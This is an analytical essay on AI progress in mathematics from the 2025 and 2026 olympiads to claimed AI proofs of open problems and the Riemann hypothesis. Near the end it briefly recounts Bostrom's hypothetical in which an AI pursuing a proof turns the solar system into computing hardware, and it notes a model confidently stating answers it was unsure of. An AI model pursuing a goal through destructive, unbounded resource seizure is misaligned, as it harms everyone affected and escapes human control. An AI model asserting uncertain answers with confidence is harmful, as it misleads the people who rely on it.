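Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the result might come to look like a "moon-landing moment" for AI, because a machine that predicts the next word had produced "genuinely creative proofs". Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the proofs and disagreed. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | How the two models did |
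|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved the way people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 ("brutal") | Not solved |

The third problem was the hardest that the models solved. It concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The obvious approach is to try particular values. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n). Since f(n) also divides the second term, it divides nⁿ. So if p is prime, f(p) is a power of p. Trying primes in the original condition then yields most of the solution.

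The models showed a weakness on the first problem, which was the easiest for people. A triangle of points has n points along each side, and n lines must cover them all. Contestants must find how many of these lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side. A person can see that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so it is enough to study n = 3. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they could not picture the triangle.

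The sixth problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered and filling the rest with strips takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. No language model found this minimum. OpenAI's model submitted no answer, and Wei said it "knew" that it had no correct solution. He considered this a step towards models that admit ignorance instead of making things up.

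Epoch AI concluded that the contest had revealed little. In May, Deep Think had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. All five problems that AI solved in 2025 were easier than both, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many easy and medium problems. Epoch AI had said before the contest that a medal would matter less than a creative solution, and had warned that the problems might not require one, so its conclusion doesn't seem to be an example of the AI effect.

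The results were therefore weak evidence of creativity but strong evidence of better proof writing. In Petrov and colleagues' test that March, most of the leading models had scored below 5% on the US olympiad. Four months later, two models each wrote five proofs without gaps. Epoch AI acknowledged this gain in reliability and thought it relevant well beyond mathematics. "We didn't learn much" is a fair judgement of the models' originality, but it understates the change in reliability.

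### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 several companies reported full marks on that year's olympiad, a score only seven of the 666 contestants achieved. The first two were Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social app RedNote. According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its model's solutions and that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. The model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in a family of three (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported the full 42 points for each.

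Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the most detailed account. Anthropic had the model write four independent solutions to each problem, without tools. Three language models judged each solution against a rubric, and all three accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then graded one solution per problem that Anthropic had chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. The model's training data ended in May, two months before the contest.

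These results remove some of the doubts from 2025. The judges accepted every solution that Opus 5 completed, so its score did not come from picking the best of many. Anthropic reran an attempt only if it hit the limit on output length, which affected one of the 24 solutions. The gold threshold fell from 35 points to 29, so the contestants apparently did not find the problems easier than the year before. Full marks also mean that the models solved both of the hardest problems, although this alone doesn't show whether they used new ideas or brute force.

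### The argument from a general method

OpenAI's researchers thought the medal was important mainly because of how they had won it. Wei wrote that it came from "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computing at the time of answering, not from a narrow method. His colleague Noam Brown contrasted it with Go and poker, where researchers had spent years on a program that could do little else. Spelled out, the argument is:

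1. The system was a general language model.
2. Its training was not specific to mathematics.
3. Proofs are hard to mark automatically, so the training did not depend on cheap checking.
4. The same training should therefore work for other tasks, including ones that are hard to mark.

If this is right, the medal is much stronger evidence about AGI than Deep Blue's victory was, because it removes the main reason to think that success in mathematics won't extend to other fields.

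**The system was a general language model.** OpenAI said it was the same kind of model that it trained for language, coding and science, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. OpenAI did not release it, so outsiders could not test it on anything else. Gary Marcus objected at the time that there was no direct evidence of its generality. Its strange prose suggested that heavy training on proofs might have damaged its other abilities. A general training method can also produce a narrow system, as it did with AlphaZero, where each trained copy could play only one game. The evidence of generality improved in 2026. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a general model, and the version that scored 42 also writes software and does office work.

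The claim that the training was not specific to mathematics is, as stated, false for both companies. Google disclosed in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) that it used extra reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving. Brown wrote that OpenAI had spent months collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data. Wei, who belonged to a team called MathGen, told Scientific American that the team had made "a mad dash" for the olympiad. Jerry Tworek, also of OpenAI, said they had done "very little IMO-specific work", which can be true even if they did a lot of work on mathematics.

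One can still make the weaker claim that the *method* was not specific to mathematics, even though much of the data was. This is significant because AlphaProof's method needed Lean and could not have worked on a legal brief. But developers who want similar results in law would need good legal data and a way to grade the model's work. Many other kinds of work have nothing like the centuries of problems with careful solutions that exist in mathematics.

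**Proofs are hard to mark automatically.** No simple program can grade a five-page proof in ordinary language, so the olympiad went beyond contests with numerical answers. Hsu counted the ability to grade such outputs among the project's general techniques. But OpenAI has not explained how it graded proofs during training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the technique depends on mathematics. Proofs are still easier to judge than most work. Mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is valid, and Wei said that mathematics is a good proving ground because it is "fairly objective", unlike poetry. Epoch AI placed proofs between work that a program can check and work that people have no well-developed standards for judging.

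By 2026 language models were grading olympiad proofs, as Anthropic's panel did. The human experts agreed with the panel on the six solutions they checked, but all six were correct, so this doesn't show that the panel would have caught a subtle error. If models can grade proofs well, the olympiad is closer to the checkable tasks than Wei suggested. But that ability would also support part of OpenAI's case, because developers might be able to train graders for other fields in the same way.

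**The same training should work elsewhere.** This prediction would need its own test even if the premises had better support. Experiments that measure whether training on mathematics improves other work are better evidence than the medal. Wei's hope that models would learn to recognise their own ignorance is a small example of the difficulty. The judges accepted all 24 of Opus 5's proofs, yet Anthropic found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor. Opus 5 is another company's model, so this does not refute Wei, but it shows that a model can be near-perfect on olympiad proofs and still be unreliable elsewhere.

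### From hours to years

Wei also argued from how long problems take people. A very good human needs about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, one minute for a MATH problem, ten for a problem from the AIME school contest and 100 for an olympiad problem, a tenfold increase at each step. If models kept progressing this way, they would be able to do tasks that take people weeks and then years.

The mathematician Daniel Litt found this last part uncertain. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Litt called the medal "obviously immensely impressive" but noted that good research takes months or years, and that one of his papers had solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. He expected AI to face much the same obstacles in research as in other jobs: keeping track of a lot of material, planning far ahead, staying consistent, and learning without clear rewards or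 enough training data. He answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

A working year has about 120,000 minutes, so moving from an olympiad problem to a year's research requires roughly three more tenfold increases in working time, as many as models had already made since school arithmetic. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* found no reason for this progress to stop. One expert told Reuters that AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems, according to South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. An OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture ten months later, and the Riemann proof came six months after that.

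In mathematics, extending the trend gave better predictions than caution did. Litt had allowed that the obstacles might soon be overcome, and he was right that the medal alone did not mean AI was close to solving the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone who took his "obviously not" as a forecast was badly misled. His list of obstacles remains more useful than his example. If AI now solves research problems because it can plan for months and learn without clear rewards, that is good evidence about other jobs too. The evidence is weaker if AI succeeds because even long proofs can be checked, or because a mathematician supplies the plan.

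The mathematician Emily Riehl was less impressed than Litt. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, she objected that models often write many solutions and submit the best, and that a research problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. When she discussed her own field with chatbots, she found them usually right on standard topics but "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model she asked made the same mistake about infinite-dimensional categories. Kevin Buzzard, the Lean enthusiast, doubted that machines able to solve olympiad problems would be useful in research. He recalled arriving at Cambridge with his own gold medal and being unable to help the mathematicians there.

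Buzzard's comparison turned out to apply poorly to machines, because a student with a medal needs years to learn modern mathematics, while a language model has already read much of it. Riehl's objection about selection no longer applies to the best models, and AI has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for far longer than nine years. Her main demand was that AI proofs should be formally verifiable, because she would never trust one that she could not check herself. In 2025 the start-up Harmonic could produce such proofs for five olympiad problems, and sixteen months after the olympiad, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also formally verifiable.

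## Open research problems solved in 2025 and 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes contest problems as "challenging puzzles with known answers, not open questions", which was one reason not to read too much into the olympiad medals. The people who set a contest problem have already solved it, and they know that a well-trained student can solve it in an hour or two with school methods. A researcher doesn't know whether a conjecture is true, or whether proving it would take methods that nobody has invented. In January 2026 Daniel Litt still put AI at about the level of a contest problem, according to Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By October AI had solved, or made substantial progress on, hundreds of open problems.

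### Ten Erdős problems that were not open

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, many of them easy to state, which makes them popular tests for AI. GPT-5 found existing solutions to some of them in the academic literature, according to AIChief, but Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted in October 2025 that it had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

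Finding them was useful. The mathematician Igor Pak told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT was "fantastic in finding the right references". But Weil had mistaken the results of a literature search for new research. Lean would not have caught the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

That same month, ChatGPT helped with a problem that really was open. Ernest Ryu of UCLA wanted to prove that Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on that point. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained some interesting steps, and Ryu put the correct steps into the next prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. Ryu supplied the problem and did all the checking, so the proof gives little evidence of what ChatGPT could have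 done alone.

### First Proof

In February 2026 a team of 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a test made up of ten problems whose solutions they had found but not published. The problems were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a larger one, and entrants had a week to solve them with AI.

The first results were poor. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that in the team's own tests, the models wrote a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two. The models could not complete the solution to another problem, even though a sketch of it had been on the problem author's website. OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. Experts had also given OpenAI's models feedback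 during the week, which broke the rules.

Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, later estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the problems in February, but nobody had formally graded the solutions. The team controlled the second round more tightly. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the work of four AI systems. The journalist Carolyn Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution. A few solutions were "flawless", and one, which impressed the referees, used a different strategy from the human proof. Seven is the combined total for all four systems, so the best single system may have solved fewer.

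First Proof partly answered the objection about known answers, since no model could have looked up most of the answers to its problems. But its authors had already proved every lemma, so they knew each had a proof of reasonable length.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs.

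Erdős did better by choosing a different unit. In the same grid, every point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 5, such as the point five steps right and the point three right and four up. If we shrink the grid by a factor of five, these distances become 1, and a large grid has about 6n such pairs. Other distances occur even more often. To find them, we can write the point (a, b) as the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When we multiply two Gaussian integers, their distances from the origin multiply too.

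The points 2 + i and 2 − i are both at distance √5 from the origin, and 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i are both at distance √13. The products (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i are both at distance √65. Each further pair doubles the number of choices but requires a larger grid. Erdős's construction gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

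The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called algebraic number fields. OpenAI describes this as pushing a familiar geometric idea in an unexpected direction. For infinitely many values of n, the new construction places n points with more unit distances than Erdős's, by a factor of a fixed power of n.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Johnson that the solution came from a general model, without human input or special training on mathematics problems. Erdős had supplied the question and the starting construction, and earlier mathematicians had developed the theory of number fields. But nobody had used that theory to break Erdős's bound, and most experts believed the conjecture was true. The number theorist Arul Shankar concluded that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the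 future of mathematics* (2026). The result showed that AI could solve problems without known answers.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a model that anyone could pay to use, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about 50 years. According to Alberto, the model was prompted to work for at least eight hours but produced a proof after one. Nine days later, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939.

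The conjecture is about rules that move each point of space to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. For example, the rule (x, y) → (x, y + x²) moves each point up by the square of its first coordinate. We can undo it by subtracting x² from the second coordinate. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule magnifies the region around each point, and a minus sign means that the rule also produces a mirror image. If the determinant is not zero at a point, we can undo the rule near that point.

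This does not guarantee that we can undo the rule everywhere at once. On a spiral ramp in a car park, each short stretch covers its own patch of ground, but a car on the second level can be directly above a car on the first, so the two are in the same place when seen from above. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that this kind of overlap never happens with polynomials if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Fable found a rule whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

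Anyone who knows calculus can check this by working out the determinant and substituting the three points. Finding the polynomials was the hard part. Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found them by brute force. The mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge, and Fable supplied the example. Mathew told Roytburg that one can check that the example is correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why it works.

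### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it does not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important by an AI so far, by a significant margin.

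In OpenAI's solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster, until the solution breaks down after a finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with about 100 copies of its model working as agents and increased to as many as 10,000. The agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, at a cost of millions of dollars. Writing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

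The proof is correct, but a dispute over where its ideas came from makes it harder to know how much the model worked out without help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Alpöge had worked for nearly a year on closely related problems, using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and that OpenAI began its effort only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

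### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published hundreds more results on 6 October. Some accounts put the number at 706 and others at 722. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives no total and refers readers to an online repository. The repository held 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The better count of results is 372, because several papers can belong to the same result. Some of these results are only partial progress.

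The average result needed about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes result needed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists a dozen of the results, any one of which could have been the result of the year in its area. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P ≠ NP). Another is a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, where the previous record was about n^2.37.

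### Counting the failures

Tao warned in Quanta Magazine that AI was having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". If companies announce only what works, outsiders can't tell whether a model solves most of the problems it tries or one in a thousand. But several of the tests do have a known number of attempts:

| Test | Problems tried | Solved or improved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, 2025 | 67 | 23 |
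| First Proof, February 2026, team's own tests | 10 | 2 |
| First Proof, June 2026, four systems together | 10 | 7 |
| Clay prize problems, OpenAI, September 2026 | 6 | 1 |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 groups |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 |

These rates are not comparable. AlphaEvolve's 23 successes were small improvements on the best known solutions, while the Clay problem was one of the most famous in mathematics. The FrontierMath Erdős score understates how many problems the model could solve in ordinary language, because Epoch AI regards writing the required Lean version as essentially a separate project.

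The failures do confirm Tao's point. The model behind the October release made publishable progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

However, selective reporting is less misleading here than in most sciences. If a laboratory tests 4,000 useless drugs, about 200 will appear to work by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so a list of the successes is worthless without the number of trials. But failing on 3,600 problems doesn't make a model more likely to produce a valid proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by luck, and any proof it produces must still pass the same checks. People had also failed to solve these problems, so solving one in eleven is far beyond what any mathematician could do.

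Selection can hide which kinds of problem suit the models. In May, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on the Erdős problems, told Physics World that as far as he knew AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples, and mathematicians may have neglected to look for counterexamples to conjectures they believed. This explanation had become much weaker by the autumn, because the October results came from nearly every area of mathematics and many of them proved what experts already believed. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says people had considered it a warm-up to the original problem since the late 1970s.

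Evidence also comes from people who chose problems for their own reasons. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He found this "not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

### Who chose and framed the problems

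All these problems came from people. Erdős and Keller posed theirs decades ago, Mathew pointed Alpöge to the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI's staff gave the agents the Clay problems. A famous conjecture also comes with precise wording, and generations of mathematicians have judged it interesting and worked out which approaches fail.

One reply is that people now do very little after choosing the problem. Liam Price, an amateur without formal training, solved Erdős problem 1196 in the spring by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This is a large change from the previous October, when Ryu had to check every step.

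The reply does not cover the choice of problem. Lauren Williams objected to the idea that mathematicians just pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them. They also have to recognise which questions are worth asking. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but the answer would probably not be interesting. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg in July that people had tried to get machines to ask mathematical questions and that the machines were "abysmal" at it. Their questions were boring, obviously true or obviously false. Even Bubeck said the models lacked a broader agenda.

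This objection is weaker for AGI than for the future of mathematics. Most skilled workers get their tasks from someone else, and an AI that could do any such task well would satisfy most definitions of AGI even if it never chose its own. The precision of the problems matters more, since few requests at work specify what would count as a solution as completely as Keller's conjecture did. The research results therefore show that AI can carry out very hard tasks with little help once someone has stated them exactly. They are much less informative about tasks where working out what is wanted is a large part of the work.

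### Known techniques and new concepts

The third objection is that the models combine techniques from their training data without forming new concepts. In February, Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said that the correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". In May, Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that the systems were still mostly rehashing methods from the literature.

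The writer TsviBT has turned this objection into a test for general intelligence. TsviBT expects AI to make large gains wherever there is algebra-like structure to work through, and so regards such gains as very weak evidence of AGI, even when they open up a new field. On this view, a narrow system could quite easily produce proofs but would be unlikely to originate mathematical concepts, because much of that work does not consist of following known rules. TsviBT would therefore see fairly strong evidence of AGI if mathematicians took many new concepts directly from a model's reasoning and built further theory on them.

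TsviBT cautions that "a new concept that mathematicians find interesting" may cover very different things, some of which a machine could find without being much closer to general intelligence. For example, in October 2025 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study ways of shuffling a set of cards. It wrote a program of about 50 lines, and one of the mathematicians noticed that the program became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of two. When they studied these cases, they discovered higher-dimensional cubes that experts had overlooked for 50 years. The structure was new and interesting, but AlphaEvolve had been searching for something else, and people had to recognise what it had found.

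Problem 1196 is a better example of a model finding a new approach. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had always begun by translating the question into probability theory, but GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof of less than a page without doing so. Jared Lichtman of Stanford compared this to discovering a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". The unit distance proof went further, because other mathematicians could use its technique. The Decoder reports that they adapted it within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Still, both proofs used existing concepts in new ways, as most good research papers do.

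In mid-2026, some experts thought AI was still far from doing more in mathematics than solving open problems. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the start-up Axiom Math, told Physics World in May that building theories was "completely out of reach right now". In August, after an early version of Astra had solved ten more open problems, Noam Brown of OpenAI said it was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

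The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best evidence that this is changing. Proofs in this area usually depend on an error-correcting code, which stores information so redundantly that a few random checks will reveal mistakes. Researchers had two standard codes, the long code and the short code. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, wrote that the proof used neither and instead "invents a completely new bizarre code". She called the code's recursive construction "alien craziness". The faster method for multiplying tables of numbers also takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

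The new code is more than a rearrangement of known steps, so it is no longer adequate to say that models only recombine. But the code does not yet pass TsviBT's test. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. The day after the release, hardly anyone understood any of the 372 results. If researchers start using the new code in other proofs, that will be good evidence that the model originated a useful concept, though the evidence will be weaker if they replace the code with something simpler and forget it.

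The test is also better for confirming generality than for ruling it out, because most professional mathematicians never introduce a concept that others build on, and most other skilled jobs do not require doing so.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that sceptics will find another reason to be sceptical whatever happens. He recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Clay problem. He compares today's sceptics to people running a shell game, because they always ask to be woken when AI does the next thing. This is a fair complaint about anyone who took up concept formation as a test only after the Navier–Stokes result, but TsviBT had proposed it before AI solved any of the famous problems.

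The computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, defends moving the goalposts for a different reason. He argues that theorems matter because people value them, and people may reasonably value proofs less when machines can produce them easily. Similarly, if someone invented alchemy, it would be reasonable for appraisers to value gold less. This is a good argument about what mathematicians should reward, but it has no bearing on how capable the machines are, since the alchemist would be just as remarkable after the price of gold fell.

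## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Nobody has a simple rule for where the next one will be, but their average frequency is predictable. Around a number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these frequencies gives an estimate of 78,627 primes below a million, which is 129 more than the true count of 78,498.

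The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how large this error can become. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the number of primes up to n is about what one would expect if each number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the error stays within about √n, apart from a factor that grows very slowly. When n is one million, √n is 1,000.

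Bernhard Riemann's version is about the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and found that the points where it equals zero control the error. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and if the zero's real part is r, the wave grows roughly like nʳ. The hypothesis is that r is 1/2 for every zero that matters, so all the waves grow like √n. AI had already proved in October that r is always between 1/8 and 7/8. That allows errors of around n^(7/8), which for n = 10²⁴ is 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Aaronson still thought the weaker result had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

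### What Alpöge and Claude released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page letter and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. He had worked with a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the archive contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. The main results are the hypothesis and four statements of a generalization, which covers the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... In the letter Alpöge mentioned a prose version of over 250,000 pages, and many articles repeated the number, but he later admitted it was a joke. The real length is 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

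Independent mathematicians began checking the code at once. By that evening, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished a separate check the next day. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run their checks, but the programs that accept or reject the proof do not depend on Claude, and anyone can rerun them.

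Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted it.

### Whose ideas they were

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, in the way that (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions. For a given degree, a higher number of repeats, or "multiplicity", gives a tighter bound. A polynomial has a repeated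 zero where both it and its derivative are zero, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear how to apply the method to the primes.

Alpöge's account of what happened next, most of which Mowshowitz reproduces, goes roughly like this:

1. On 6 October OpenAI published its large release. Alpöge recognised one of the arguments in it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.
2. Alpöge chose the strategy. In a simplified "toy" problem he had two quite different ideas that worked together, one of them new, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem.
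3. The toy problem led the two of them to try a chain of theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries.
4. Claude proposed the length of the chain. For a sum over the primes up to X it should have √X links, so about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".
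5. Claude worked out much of the rest, in a field where Alpöge admits to having little mastery. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".
6. By 16 November they had the generalized result.

Maier credits Claude with the idea of using the chain. Alpöge, more cautiously, writes that the toy problem "led us" to the chain and credits Claude only with its length. He also warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing its summaries, and that those parts might make no sense. The division of credit is therefore the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that made the model.

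Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof on its own, and an earlier failure is some evidence for this. In August someone asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, though Anthropic reported a new related result as a by-product, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved". Three months later Claude succeeded with Alpöge's guidance. But the guidance wasn't the only change, since OpenAI had also published the argument Alpöge started from, and the model may have improved.

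It is also hard to separate Alpöge's skill from his access to unreleased models. The number theorist who blogs under the name Persiflage considers him perhaps the most adept individual at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, attributes this partly to skill and partly to better models and more computing power, without knowing the proportions. The obvious experiment is to give the same model to other number theorists and see what they prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute has a practical version of the problem, because it wrote the rules for its $1 million prize before anyone expected AI to matter. As of 4 December it had not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

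Marcus argues that if models still need a human guide, AGI has not arrived. That is a good argument about November 2026 but a weaker one about the next five years, because the kind of help models need has been changing quickly. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu still had to check every step of ChatGPT's work. Thirteen months later Alpöge supplied a direction, and Claude carried the argument into areas where he could not have checked it himself. Choosing the direction may turn out to be the hardest part to automate, and Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. Still, models' earlier needs for help did not last for years, and anyone who expects this one to last that long has to explain why it is different.

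### A test named in advance

Yudkowsky wrote that, over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Some of the earlier statements fit this description. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, who would later check the proof, said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems" (quoted in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström, 2026). Yudkowsky himself had called a proof a dangerous threshold in a late 2024 post, which *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to.

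Other examples fit less well. Williams cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom used the story to show how a harmless-sounding goal could have terrible consequences. Almost any hard problem would have worked, and he was not proposing a proof as a warning sign. Häggström had also wanted to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, but when he looked it up, he found that it was about P versus NP. The evidence for a few clear warnings in 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for three decades of them.

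Even a few clear warnings are valuable because they prevent people from choosing the test after seeing the result. Suppose there are 100 famous open problems, and AI has a 3% chance of solving each one this year if AGI is far off and a 20% chance if AGI is near. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the problems as independent.) The chance that AI solves at least one is 95% if AGI is far off and almost 100% if it is near, so the news that AI has solved a famous problem has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. If AI solves a single problem chosen beforehand, the ratio is 20 to 3, or nearly 7.

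Naming a test in advance also makes the result harder to dismiss afterwards, but it doesn't show that the 3% and the 20% are right. Garry Kasparov and George Johnson had named chess and Go in advance too, and Sutherland's remark seems to depend on their assumption that only a broadly intelligent machine could succeed. Terence Tao gave the best reason for that assumption in a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes. Mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Making such connections is an impressive ability, but a machine might have it only in mathematics.

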